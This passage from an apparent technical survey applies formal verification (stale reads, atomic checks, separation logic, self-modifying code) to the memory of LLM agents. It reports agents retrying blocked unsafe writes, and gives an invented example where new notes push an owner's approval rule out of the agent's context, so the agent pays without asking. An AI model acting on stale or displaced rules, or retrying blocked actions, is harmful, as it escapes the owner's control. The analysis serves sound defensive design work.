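In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of check on a real database. They tested sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and made changes just before the write, the worst moment. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as an audit update, altered the record without affecting safety. The percentages below are shares of all decisions.

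| Check | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if the record's version has changed | 0% | 36.4% |
| Test the safety condition inside the write | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the record for the check and the write | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a separate permission service, then write | 9.1% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check at all. When other writers made changes at random times instead, unsafe writes with that check never exceeded 0.2% of attempts, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault. The lock did well partly because it was held only during the check and the write, about half a millisecond, and not while a model was generating.

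Checking versions also requires a record of which version the agent read, and the model is a poor choice for keeping it. When the check relied on the version number in the model's own request, 4.9% of decisions across three models led to unsafe writes. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small model that often misstated the number. When the software kept the number, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

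A condition tested inside the write protects only against the hazards it covers. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, including an approval that expired after the read and a quota stored in another table. The check failed to catch any of the five in any trial. In the purchasing example, testing *p* ≤ *r* would not detect that the owner no longer wants the goods.

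Rereading memory doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acting on an outdated plan. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe an agent that retrieves the latest shipping plan and the latest customer requirement, which is now a cancellation, but still ships the order because the plan was based on the earlier requirement. In 30 workflows with a change inserted after planning, an agent that checked only whether its memory was current acted on the old plan every time. Their system, PlanFence, links each plan to the exact versions of memory it used and compares them with the current versions before acting. It completed all 30 workflows correctly. PlanFence depends on application code to record the links, and it leaves a short gap between the last comparison and the action.

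A stricter comparison blocks more work that is harmless, so *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes checking whether the new facts falsify a condition that justified the action. Someone has to write those conditions down, and the target system still has to make the final step atomic.

A blocked agent may also retry the unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues found that models did so after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and the current value.

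### Khan's formal model of stale generation

Khan gives stale reads an exact definition, using the model of read, generation and write phases. Each completed operation leaves a record in a log, and the length of the log serves as the clock. An operation *i* shows stale generation if another agent's operation *j* writes to a cell *c* that *i* has read, such that

- read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*, and
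- the value *i* read from *c* differs from the value *j* wrote there.

Khan formalises this and three other anomalies in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems:

- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before it acts.
- **Causal cascade:** the system cancels an operation but keeps a later one that relied on its results.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent issues two or more effects in one order and the system carries them out in another.

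A model checker, which explores the possible runs of a small system, found an example of each with at most two agents.

The four anomalies define a chain of consistency levels. L0 permits all of them, and each later level rules out one more: stale generation at L1, causal cascades at L2, reordering at L3 and phantom tools at L4. Khan concedes that the list of levels is mathematically trivial and that this order is one of 24 possible. The substantive contribution is the machine-checked proofs that some mechanism achieves each level.

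A snapshot is not enough for L1. The model checker found a counterexample in which one agent reads an empty cell at time 0, another writes a value there at time 1, and the first commits at time 2. The first agent's snapshot was accurate at time 0, but the agent acted on it at time 2, after the cell had changed, just as D does when it pays 450. Khan also proves, under two assumptions about how operations are logged, that every operation in a run free of stale generation meets one of two conditions. Between its read and its commit, either nothing writes to the cells it read, or any writes leave the values it read unchanged.

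The main proofs use Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the Rust language. They comprise 274 separate proof obligations and cover three kinds of result:

- The programs that detect anomalies in a log match their formal definitions. For causal cascades, the detector for plain logs may also raise false alarms.
- Three working runtimes prevent stale generation. One uses locks. Another uses serialisable snapshot isolation, which lets an operation work from a snapshot and cancels it if anything it read has changed by the time it commits. The third skips that check for operations that write nothing, so its proof holds only if every operation writes something.
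- Separate models, each with an executable version, achieve L2, L3 and L4.

The proofs assume, among other things, that Verus and the standard lock used by the Rust code are correct, and that an operation's writes to memory all take effect at once.

### What Khan measured

Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads with GPT-4o. In the first, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes to it, which makes stale generation inevitable, and it occurred in every session. In the second, a planner finishes before an executor starts, which nearly rules it out, and it occurred in 1% of sessions. In the third, a reporter, a triager and an engineer pass a support ticket between them and their work can overlap, and it occurred in 35% of sessions. Khan designed the first two workloads to produce extreme rates and says that none of the three figures is an estimate of how common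 the problem is in real use.

Another 900 sessions compared an unguarded runtime with the two kinds of protection, locking and snapshot isolation. Locking eliminated stale generation in all three workloads. Snapshot isolation eliminated it in two but left 3% in the ticket workload, where the triager sometimes passed a decision on without writing anything and so skipped the check. In the editing workload, both methods eliminated stale generation but discarded the reviewer's update in every session.

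Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process) on one workload, and Khan could not detect a difference in average token use on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on the ticket workload. These increases are much smaller than *CoAgent*'s argument would suggest, but Khan's sessions were short and involved at most three agents and a few cells. When Khan made up to 16 agents compete for the same cells, each cancelled operation under snapshot isolation required roughly one extra generation, and the estimated waiting time under locking grew several-fold.

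Outside such tests, there is better evidence for a simpler fault, the lost update, in which one write silently erases another. Users of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, reported that a to-do list visible during a run vanished at the end. A later step had overwritten the list with an empty value. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items and showed that both survived when the software merged updates instead of replacing the old value. Khan also proved that this kind of merging never loses a contribution. In Letta, four agents asked to add steps to a shared plan lost 18 of 24 additions. Khan notes that Letta's documentation warns of such losses and advises each agent to write in a separate section.

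Khan found no stale generation in 600 existing logs of multi-agent runs, but few of them had the necessary pattern of reads and writes. Khan also found no deployed framework that allows it between agents, since the ones examined, LangGraph and Letta, reload memory whenever the model generates. Reloading reduces the concern about old copies of cells, but it helps less with a plan already in the model's context, which may depend on an old value even when the memory is current.

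### Does the result depend on deterministic models?

Khan assumes that a model's inputs determine its output. One objection is that an agent that read a stale value might have written exactly the same thing after reading the new one. If outputs are random, a single run cannot show whether the stale read made a difference.

Khan defends the assumption of determinism by arguing that some workflow engines enforce deterministic replay, and that the definitions concern what happened in a recorded run, however the model produced it. The second argument is stronger because the machine-checked proofs allow an operation to write any value, so they never use determinism. The assumption matters only for the further claim that a stale read affected the agent's decision.

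Khan accepts the objection to that claim. To measure how often it applies, Khan gave agents the same context with the newer value substituted. In a controlled task, the decision changed in 75% of 200 cases. In the logged sessions, where the agent had originally read a cell before anyone wrote to it, the substitution changed all 43 of the reviewer's decisions, 18 of the engineer's 33 and none of the editor's 100. The detector therefore overcounts harmful cases, and how much depends on the agent's job. A clean log also doesn't prove that the next run will be clean.

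For the purchasing agent, the atomic check avoids the question because it compares *p* with the current limit in the same way no matter how randomly the model chose *p*.

### One agent, and actions that cannot be undone

Khan's definition requires two different agents, so it would not cover the purchasing example if the log recorded everything under one assistant's name. Counting D, C and the owner as separate agents solves this. The proofs don't require them to be separate assistants, but every activity must use the verified runtime, and an owner who edits a memory file directly bypasses it.

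Some single-agent designs closely fit Khan's model of a read, a generation and a write. In *MemCode* (2026), a background process has a language model merge or update stored facts, then archives the old ones with pointers to their replacements. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a "thinker" adds to a block of reasoning while a "writer" summarises the same block for the user. This agent fits less well because the thinker's text becomes visible as it is produced, whereas Khan assumes that an operation's writes appear all at once.

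Payments raise a harder problem because a runtime can cancel a write to memory but cannot recall money or an email. Suppose D pays 450 during an operation, and the runtime then detects that `limit` has changed and cancels the operation. This discards D's note that it has paid but does not return the money, so a second attempt may pay again. L1 therefore does not give the purchasing agent its safety property. The runtime has to check for changes before the payment takes effect.

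*Atomix* (2026) separates executing a tool call from settling its effects, so it can delay an irreversible action until earlier work on the same resources is complete. A difficulty remains when the owner's record and the payment service belong to different organisations, because no single atomic step covers both. Zheng and colleagues' 9.1% came from a split of this kind.

Santos-Grueiro handles this split with a reservation, which is a permit for one exact action that expires and works only once. The approval service issues the permit, and the service that performs the action uses it up in the same step. Machine-checked proofs show that a permit works only once and only for its exact action, provided that the services issuing approvals are honest and every protected action goes through the check. The owner's side must still decide what happens to a permit for 450 that it has already issued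 when the limit is lowered to 200.

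## Separation logic: proving that a change leaves the rest of memory alone

The proofs so far have tracked one or two cells, but a consolidation pass should also leave thousands of other cells alone. Ordinary Hoare triples handle this badly because they guarantee nothing about variables that their postconditions don't mention. *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic* (Vafeiadis and Parkinson, 2007) gives the example {*x* = 4} *y* := 5 {*x* = 4}. The triple is true, yet the command changes *y*, which appears in neither the precondition nor the postcondition.

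Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed from about 2000, provides that assurance. Its triples describe only the cells a command uses, and its frame rule establishes that all other cells keep their contents. According to O'Hearn's review article *Separation Logic*, the rule is named after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is how to describe an action's effects without listing everything that stays the same.

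### Two cells and the frame rule

Assertions in separation logic describe a heap, which is a finite collection of cells, each with an address and a content. Three kinds of assertion are enough for what follows:

- *l* ↦ *v*, read "*l* points to *v*", means that the heap consists of exactly one cell, at address *l*, and that it contains *v*. A dash in place of *v* stands for any content.
- emp means that the heap has no cells.
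- P ∗ Q, the separating conjunction, means that the heap splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q.

The assertion *x* ↦ 3 ∗ *x* ↦ 3 is therefore always false, because the cell at *x* cannot be in both parts. For the same reason, *x* ↦ 3 ∗ *y* ↦ 3 implies that *x* and *y* are different addresses, whereas with an ordinary "and" they could be the same address.

O'Hearn's two-cell example links the cells at *x* and *y* into a loop. The command [*x*] := *y* stores the value of *y* in the cell at address *x*.

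- {*x* ↦ – ∗ *y* ↦ –} [*x*] := *y* {*x* ↦ *y* ∗ *y* ↦ –}
- {*x* ↦ *y* ∗ *y* ↦ –} [*y*] := *x* {*x* ↦ *y* ∗ *y* ↦ *x*}

If *x* is 10 and *y* is 42, cell 10 ends up containing 42 and cell 42 ends up containing 10. Both steps rest on the same axiom, {*l* ↦ –} [*l*] := *v* {*l* ↦ *v*}, which mentions only the cell that the command writes. The frame rule extends it to the larger heap:

- Given {P} C {Q},
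- conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

R is called the frame. For the command [*x*] := *y*, the frame is *y* ↦ –, and for [*y*] := *x*, it is *x* ↦ *y*. The ∗ requires *x* and *y* to be different addresses. If they could be the same, writing to one would change the other, and the conclusion could be false.

The rule works because a triple {P} C {Q} in separation logic, unlike one in Hoare logic, also guarantees that C never faults when it starts from a heap satisfying P. Using a cell outside the heap counts as a fault, so P must cover every cell C uses except those it creates. If C runs without a fault when the cells in R are missing, it cannot be using them when they are present.

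### When the frame rule is sound

This argument assumes that commands behave in a certain way. As Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang (2007) recount in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, Yang and O'Hearn had earlier identified two properties that a command needs:

- Safety monotonicity: if C cannot fault from a given heap, it cannot fault from a larger one.
- The frame property: suppose C cannot fault from a heap σ₀, and it runs on a larger heap made of σ₀ and σ₁. The result must consist of σ₁, unchanged, together with a heap that C could have produced from σ₀ alone.

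The frame rule is sound for a command exactly when the command has both properties. Calcagno and colleagues express them as one condition. Let f(σ) be the set of heaps that a command may produce from σ, or a special value, "fault", which ranks above every set. Let σ₁ • σ₂ be the heap that combines σ₁ and σ₂ when they have no cell in common. The command is a local action if, for all such σ₁ and σ₂,

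f(σ₁ • σ₂) ⊑ f(σ₁) ∗ {σ₂}.

The symbol ⊑ means that every outcome of the command on the left is also possible on the right. Adding the cells in σ₂ therefore creates no new outcomes for the rest of the heap, and the command leaves σ₂ unchanged.

One of their examples of a non-local command sets every existing cell to 0. If the heap has a single cell *l* containing 2, the command *C* changes its value to 0, so {*l* ↦ 2} *C* {*l* ↦ 0} is true. With *l*′ ↦ 2 as the frame, the frame rule would let us conclude that *l*′ still contains 2 afterwards, but the command sets *l*′ to 0 as well.

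Calcagno and colleagues note that programmers typically cannot define an operation in C or Java that acts on whatever memory cells happen to exist. An agent's memory tool could easily offer one, such as "delete everything" or "summarise all notes older than a month".

### Ownership and resource invariants

Concurrent separation logic extends these ideas to activities that run at the same time. Its main rule is:

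- Given {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂},
- conclude {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

Each activity owns the cells in its precondition, and no other activity may use them. *Concurrent Separation Logic* (Brookes and O'Hearn, 2016) illustrates the rule with a program that sorts the two halves of an array in parallel. The proof for each half does not refer to the other half. A rely-guarantee proof would have to state and check that neither activity changes the other's half.

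Activities that need the same cells can share them through a lock. A resource invariant describes the cells that the lock owns while no activity holds it. An activity that takes the lock gains ownership of those cells, may break the invariant while it works, and must restore it before releasing the lock. If I is the resource invariant and {P ∗ I} C {Q ∗ I} is provable, then {P} C {Q} holds when C runs under the lock.

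Ownership can also move between threads. In another of Brookes and O'Hearn's examples, one thread creates a cell and puts its address in a buffer, and a second thread takes the address out, uses the cell and frees it. The buffer's invariant is that it owns the cell when it is full and owns nothing when it is empty. After the hand-over, the first thread still has the address in a variable, but its postcondition is emp, so its proof can no longer justify using the cell.

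Brookes and O'Hearn's soundness proof requires resource invariants to be precise, meaning that any heap has at most one part that satisfies the invariant. Otherwise it may be unclear which cells' ownership is being transferred. Reynolds found that arbitrary invariants can make the logic unsound when it also includes a standard rule for combining postconditions. For example, the invariant "a note stating the owner's budget" would be imprecise if two notes stated it. An invariant that names the cell `limit` avoids the problem.

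### A consolidation pass that owns only the notes

In the purchasing example, the consolidation, C, could rewrite `limit`, so the proof had to bound what it might write there. Suppose instead that C owns only a region of notes. Let notes(N) mean that the heap consists of the cells in that region and that their texts are N. This illustrative proof has two lines:

- {notes(N)} C {notes(N′) for some N′}
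- {notes(N) ∗ `limit` ↦ 500} C {notes(N′) ∗ `limit` ↦ 500 for some N′}

The second line follows from the first by the frame rule. The second line holds whatever the model writes in the notes, so the proof doesn't have to assume anything about how well the model summarises. The proof also doesn't have to interpret any text, whereas the rely-guarantee proof had to compare the old and new figures in `limit`.

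The deliberation, D, still has to read `limit`, and other activities may need to read it at the same time. Calcagno and colleagues describe a version of ownership that allows this by dividing the permission for a cell into fractions. Two activities that each hold half can both read the cell, but writing requires the whole permission, so the owner would have to collect every share before changing `limit`.

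The difficult part is proving the first line, which requires that C not fault when it has only the notes. For an ordinary program, we prove this from the code. But C includes a model call, and the model's output could contain any address. If the memory tool writes to any address in that output, the first line is false and the frame rule can't be applied. We can prove the line if the tool rejects addresses outside the notes, because the proof then depends on the tool's code, which is fixed.

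Even then, C can write "the budget is now 1,000" in a note of its own. This leaves `limit` unchanged, as the proof guarantees, but D may read C's note as well as `limit`.

### A rule that nobody changed but the agent no longer reads

Agents often find notes by searching rather than by address. In another invented example, an agent has more notes than fit in its context, so the software scores each note against the current task and loads the two best matches. The cell `rule` contains "Ask the owner before paying a new supplier". The agent is about to pay a new supplier when C writes two notes about that supplier's products.

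| Cell | Score for this task | Loaded before C's writes? | Loaded after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new note | 0.90 | did not exist | yes |
| Second new note | 0.85 | did not exist | yes |
| `rule` | 0.80 | yes | no |
| First older rival | 0.75 | yes | no |
| Second older rival | 0.60 | no | no |

C wrote only to cells it had created, so the frame rule correctly proves that the text of `rule` is unchanged. But the agent never sees that text, so it pays without asking.

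Writing the new notes was a local action, but retrieval is not, because it lacks the frame property. Let σ₀ contain the three original notes and a cell *m* for the search result, and let σ₁ contain the two new notes. Run on σ₀ alone, retrieval puts `rule` and the first older rival in *m*. If retrieval were local, it would put the same two notes in *m* when run on σ₀ and σ₁ together, but it puts the two new notes there instead. Safety monotonicity still holds, since retrieval does not fault in either case.

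The same failure appears in the triples. For the heap σ₀, "*m* includes `rule`" is a true postcondition of retrieval. The frame rule would keep that postcondition when the new notes are added as a frame, even though it would no longer be true. Calcagno and colleagues prove that concurrent separation logic is sound if every primitive command is local. Anyone who adds this kind of retrieval as a primitive command therefore loses that guarantee for the whole logic.

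The example distinguishes a cell's content from its influence. The content is preserved if the text is the same afterwards, and the influence is preserved if the cell still affects the decisions it would have affected before. The frame rule proves only that the content is preserved. Deleting notes can also change the influence of an untouched cell. If C removes a well-matched note, an outdated one saying "this supplier is pre-approved" may move up into the top two.

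Some guarantees require only that a record's content be preserved. The payment tool that compares the price with the owner's stored limit reads that record by address, so no new note can prevent the tool from finding it. If a rule works only when the model reads it, the rule's influence on the model must be preserved too.

### Ways to preserve a rule's influence

One remedy is to keep important rules in a region that the software loads by address before every deliberation. Loading `rule` by address is a local action, and its footprint contains no note except `rule`. If C cannot write to that region, no number of new notes can keep the rule out of the context. The region takes up space in every context, so it can hold only a limited number of rules, and someone has to choose them.

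Loading a rule does not make the model follow it. The model's output can depend on everything in its context, so a new note saying "the owner has already approved this supplier" may change whether the model follows `rule`. The frame property has no analogue for a model's decisions, because adding text to the context can lead the model to decisions it would never have made from the original text.

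Another remedy is to count the whole search index as retrieval's footprint. Let index(M) mean that M is the complete list of notes, with nothing missing. The triple for a search with query *q* is then

{index(M) ∗ *m* ↦ –} retrieve(*q*) {index(M) ∗ *m* ↦ top₂(M, *q*)}.

This is sound because nobody can add a note outside M. Calcagno and colleagues describe a similar change for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. Suppose each place can hold at most one token, so a move requires an empty destination. If the state lists only the occupied places, moves are not local, because adding a token at the destination blocks a move that was possible before. Moves become local when the state also lists the empty places. A proof can then own the fact that a place is empty, just as a proof with index(M) can own the fact that no better match exists.

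The drawback is that C also needs the index to add a note, so C and D have to take turns, and after each of C's passes the proof must establish again that the search will find `rule`. The frame rule still proves that cells outside the index, such as `limit`, are unchanged, but it can't prove the same of the search results. It would take less work to keep rules and ordinary notes in separate indexes and search each one separately. C could then add any number of notes without displacing a rule, as long as it cannot write to the rule index.

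### The fiction of disjointness

Programmers often want to treat data as separate even when the implementation shares memory. *Concurrent Abstract Predicates* (Dinsdale-Young, Dodds and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a set stored as a linked list, where one thread removes 5 while another removes 6. The two numbers are independent, but both threads must traverse the same list, so the memory cannot be divided between them.

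Their logic has two predicates for reasoning about the threads: in(*h*, *v*) means that the set *h* contains *v*, and out(*h*, *v*) means that it does not. Each predicate also gives the thread holding it exclusive permission to add or remove *v*. A thread holding in(*h*, 5) and another holding in(*h*, 6) can therefore work as if they had separate memory, which Dinsdale-Young and colleagues call "a fiction of disjointness". Whoever writes the set module must prove that each predicate is self-stable, meaning that no change the module lets other threads make can falsify it. Proofs about programs that use the module can then ignore interference between threads inside it.

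For the retrieval example, a memory module could offer a predicate meaning "a search for *q* will return `rule`". With a plain top-two search, nobody could prove that predicate self-stable, because C may add the notes that score 0.90 and 0.85. To justify the fiction, the module has to change. It could reject notes that would displace a rule, but scores depend on the task, and it cannot check a note against future tasks. It is easier to reserve one of the two places for the best-matching rule. If there is only one rule, the predicate is then self-stable whatever ordinary notes C adds. If there are several, the module also has to control changes to the rules or reserve more places.

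A reserved place serves much the same purpose as a region that the software always loads, but the predicate has the advantage that D's proof does not depend on how the module provides it. Dinsdale-Young and colleagues verify two different locks against one specification, and two different sets against another. Similarly, a supplier could replace the search algorithm and redo only the module's proof.

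### Sentences whose meaning depends on other sentences

All these remedies treat a note as a cell with its own content, but a note's meaning may depend on other notes. If `limit` contains "500" and another note contains "all amounts are in euros", changing the second note to "all amounts are in pounds" changes what the limit permits without changing the text in `limit`.

Separation logic already handles explicit dependencies of this kind. An assertion that a tree starts at address *r* covers every cell of the tree, not just the one at *r*. Similarly, the footprint of "the owner permits spending up to 500 euros" could include both notes. C would then need to own both before it could change the meaning of either. In free text, however, any note can qualify any other without linking to it. A note that reads "spending rules are suspended during the sale" affects `limit`, but the system may have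 no record of that dependency.

Defining ∗ on meanings instead of texts would generally break two conditions that Calcagno and colleagues place on the operation that combines two pieces of state. The operation must be commutative, so that order does not matter, and cancellative, so that if combining *a* with *b* gives the same result as combining *a* with *c*, then *b* and *c* are equal. Texts at separate addresses satisfy both conditions. Combining meanings is not always commutative, because "Spend at most 500" followed by "ignore any earlier limit" permits more than the same sentences in the opposite order. It is not always cancellative either, because "ignore every other note" can give the same result when combined with two different notes.

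Free-text meanings therefore do not fit this framework, and nobody appears to have built a separation logic for them. Structured data can fit, for example if `limit` stores an amount, a currency and the purchases it covers. If the payment tool reads only that cell, no other sentence can change what the tool allows.

### RGSep: local and shared memory in one proof

Some memory cells must be shared by several activities while others stay private, and neither rely-guarantee reasoning nor concurrent separation logic handles this mixture well. Vafeiadis and Parkinson object that rely-guarantee reasoning requires checking a specification against every change to the state, even one that obviously cannot interfere. Concurrent separation logic avoids this, but it uses invariants to describe shared cells. An invariant describes one state at a time, so expressing a relation between states, such as "this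 value never rises", often requires many auxiliary variables.

Vafeiadis and Parkinson's logic, RGSep, divides the state into a local part, which only one thread can access, and a shared part, which all threads can access. Proofs use separation logic for the local part and rely and guarantee conditions for the shared part. The parallel rule is the rely-guarantee composition rule with ∗ in place of ∧, so the conclusion becomes R, G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊢ {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}. Here ∗ divides the local state between the threads, but both sides may describe the same shared state. The rule reduces to the ordinary rely-guarantee rule when there is no local state, and to the parallel rule of concurrent separation logic when there is no shared state.

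Rely and guarantee conditions in RGSep are sets of actions, and each action describes only the cells it changes. For the purchasing agent, one action could replace `limit` ↦ *m* with `limit` ↦ *n*, where *n* ≤ *m*. The action doesn't have to specify that every other shared cell keeps its value. RGSep keeps the frame rule, but because the frame may mention shared cells, it must be stable under both the rely and the guarantee, unless the command never touches shared state.

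D can keep its copy of the limit, its chosen price and its draft plan in local state, and C can do the same with its unfinished summaries. When C publishes a summary, ownership of the new cell moves from C's local state to the shared state. The proof has to check stability only for assertions about shared cells.

If D searches all the notes, however, they are all shared. D's proof would then need an assertion such as "at most one note outranks `rule` for this task". An action that lets C add arbitrary notes makes that assertion unstable, because C's two writes raise the number of such notes from zero to two. RGSep therefore detects the retrieval problem, but the engineer still has to restrict C or change the search.

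### Threads that disagree about the order of events

The original RGSep assumes that all threads see changes to memory in the same order, which modern processors and programming languages do not always guarantee. Suppose *x* and *y* start at 0, and one thread sets *x* to 1 while another sets *y* to 1. A third thread may see the new *x* and the old *y*, while a fourth sees the new *y* and the old *x*, so these two threads see the changes in different orders.

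Arlt and Vafeiadis (2026), in *RGSep under Release/Acquire Consistency*, prove that a restricted version of RGSep is still sound in release-acquire, a memory model that permits this disagreement. The model still guarantees that if a thread sees one change, it also sees the changes that came before it. If a thread writes 7 to *x* and then 1 to *y*, another thread that sees the 1 will also see the 7. Many existing RGSep proofs therefore carry over unchanged. The Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) has checked all of the results.

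They also show that RGSep is unsound in two slightly weaker models, one of which is causal consistency. An agent's memory may be spread over several machines, so anyone applying an RGSep proof to it has to know which ordering the store guarantees, not just that the store is labeled "consistent".

The release-acquire result has two gaps that affect agents. It does not cover moving a cell from shared to local state, so it cannot yet give the usual specification for taking a lock. It also does not cover atomic steps that access several locations. The payment step in the purchasing example reads the owner's limit and makes the payment in one atomic step, so the result does not cover it if the limit and the payment record are in separate locations.

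### A verified operating system kernel

For ordinary code, proofs in this tradition now cover whole systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on several processor cores at once, with interrupts and devices that write directly to memory. The proof concerns the compiled machine code and a detailed model of the hardware, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct.

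They build on Iris, a modern separation logic implemented in Rocq. They prove, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world" and no crash or other error occurs, the only output the system can produce in response is "hello world". The theorem covers every order in which the cores might take their steps and specifies which errors may occur.

The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich set the overall plan and helped design the specifications, and they used Claude Code extensively to write proofs and intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V processor model.

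The theorem is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. It does not rule out one process learning another's data, and it depends on the proof checker and the hardware model being correct. But the result weakens the objection that verifying agents would take too much labour because they are realistic concurrent systems. Specification is now the harder problem. The xv6 proof starts from a formal account of what each processor instruction does, and there is no comparable account of how a model will respond to a note. The proof also assumes that the kernel's own instructions are read-only, and this assumption fails for an agent that edits its instructions.

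A language model more closely resembles the unverified programs that xv6 can run in a sandbox. Without assuming anything about what such a program computes, the proof shows that it cannot corrupt the kernel or modify files, except through files that were already open when it started. The same approach could verify a memory server for an agent, with the model as the unverified program. But the sandboxed program can still print to the console, so the theorem places no limit on what appears there until the next restart. In the purchasing agent, a payment tool that accepts any amount the model requests would leave a similar gap.

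## Stored text and code that direct the agent's next steps

The xv6 proof assumes that the kernel's instructions don't change while it runs. An agent's memory store can hold plans, skills and standing instructions that the agent follows and edits, so a write to one cell can change the program being verified. *No Attack Required* (2026) describes a common format in which a skill is a directory containing a SKILL.md file. The file gives a name, a description and step-by-step instructions in ordinary language, and the directory may also contain scripts. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions. It reads the full instructions when a task matches a description, and opens the scripts as needed.

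Ordinary Hoare logic cannot represent an edit to a skill. In {P} C {Q}, the command C is fixed text, and the proof follows the structure of that text. Suppose a program contains the command "run whatever is in the cell `buy`". Replacing the contents of `buy` leaves that command unchanged, but a triple that was true of it before may now be false.

### Machine code as an ordinary data structure

Programs changed their own code long before language models did. In *Certified self-modifying code*, Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007) list boot loaders, dynamic linking, code encryption and run-time optimisation among the uses of self-modifying code. They point out that Hoare logic and type systems assume fixed code, and they drop that assumption by treating code as a regular data structure in memory. This lets them apply separation logic to both instructions and data, and prove frame rules that hold even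 when a program rewrites itself.

Their specifications divide code into blocks, which may overlap and need not always be in memory. When execution starts at an address, one of the blocks specified for that address must be in memory there. For a program that switches an instruction between two versions, the proof would describe both versions and show that one of them is in place whenever execution reaches that instruction.

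Shao and colleagues checked the soundness of their logic in Coq and verified small programs for MIPS and x86 processors, including some that generate code as they run. The proofs do not show that a program terminates, and according to *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019), someone has to annotate each program with invariants by hand. The field has grown slowly, and Buzzetti (2026), in *Smocq*, still finds few ways to prove such programs safe. Buzzetti offers a detailed proof of a toy program but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs running software.

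### A compiler that writes the code it then runs

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code during execution and then runs the result. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen (2010) verified two such compilers with the HOL4 proof assistant. Their source language has eight instructions, which can push, pop, swap and subtract numbers on a stack, jump to another instruction, or stop the program. These are enough to compute a greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction.

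In Myreen's logic, {p} c {q} means that if p holds and the code c is in memory, execution always reaches a state where q holds, c is still there and nothing outside p has changed. Code is simply data that is safe to execute. Let "code *d*" mean that memory contains *d* and the processor can safely execute it, and let "data *d*" mean only that memory contains *d*. Four rules connect the two:

- {p} c {q} is equivalent to {p ∗ code c} ∅ {q ∗ code c}, where ∅ means that no code appears in the middle of the triple. Code can therefore appear in preconditions and postconditions like any other part of memory.
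- If a postcondition includes code *d*, one may replace it with data *d*.
- If a triple holds with data *d* in its precondition, it also holds with code *d* there.
- A jump to an address held in a register turns data *d* into code *d*.

The last rule deals with outdated instructions in the processor's cache. A processor fetches instructions from copies in an instruction cache, while ordinary reads and writes go to memory, so it may execute the old copy after a program overwrites an instruction. According to Intel's manual, modified code is safe to run after a jump. Myreen assumes that only one type of jump clears the cache, so the proof depends on as little of the manual's loose wording as possible. Shao and colleagues left the cache out of their model, so their proofs do not address this hazard.

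An invariant called `jit_inv` links the source program to the generated code. It requires that:

- memory contains the source program's stack and the free space the source program expects;
- memory contains, as code, the translation of the source program;
- the processor is about to execute the translation of the next source instruction.

Myreen proves that whenever the source program can step from state *s* to state *t*, the generated code takes the machine from a state satisfying `jit_inv` for *s* to one satisfying it for *t*. Induction extends this to every run that reaches the stop instruction. A separate proof shows that the code generator establishes `jit_inv` initially. The final theorem combines these results to show that if the source program stops with a certain stack, and the compiler receives that program as a string and has enough space for the generated code, then the machine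 always terminates with the same stack.

The second compiler translates instructions only when execution reaches them. An untranslated branch starts as a call to the code generator, which produces the missing code and then overwrites the call with a direct jump to it. Because the running code triggers changes to itself, the invariant records which instructions have a translation and where it is, and accepts either form of each branch. The proof scripts for this version are about twice as long as those for the first.

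In *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2022) later verified a compiler that reuses the proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler. They still trust the assembler and a few routines written in C, such as the one that installs machine code in memory. Their theorem does not depend on the heuristics that choose which functions to compile, so a bad choice makes the program slower but leaves its results correct. A language model could similarly choose when an agent runs a proved procedure without being able to make the procedure wrong.

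### An edited instruction and an out-of-date cache

An agent's context can be out of date, much as an instruction cache can. Suppose the purchasing agent's deliberation, D, loads a skill that allows orders from any supplier. While D plans, the consolidation, C, edits the skill to exclude one supplier. D may still order from that supplier because the copy in its context has not changed. Myreen's rules suggest treating the edited skill as data and not assuming that D has the new version until D reloads it.

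Clearing a cache removes the old instructions, but reloading a skill usually adds the new text to a context that still contains the old text and plans based on it. The agents that retrieved a customer's cancellation and shipped the order anyway had this problem. Unlike a processor, which fetches one instruction at each step, a model reads both versions of the skill and may follow either.

In Myreen's model, the cache may refresh any entry at any moment, but a refresh copies bytes from memory, so it never makes an accurate entry inaccurate. Context compaction, however, rewrites text instead of copying it, so it can make an accurate instruction inaccurate even when nobody has edited the original.

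Unlike most agents, the two compilers also have a fixed source program that defines what the changing code should do. An agent usually edits a skill to change what the skill does, so a proof should not require the new version to be equivalent to the old one. The proof needs a specification that every version must meet.

### Nested Hoare triples

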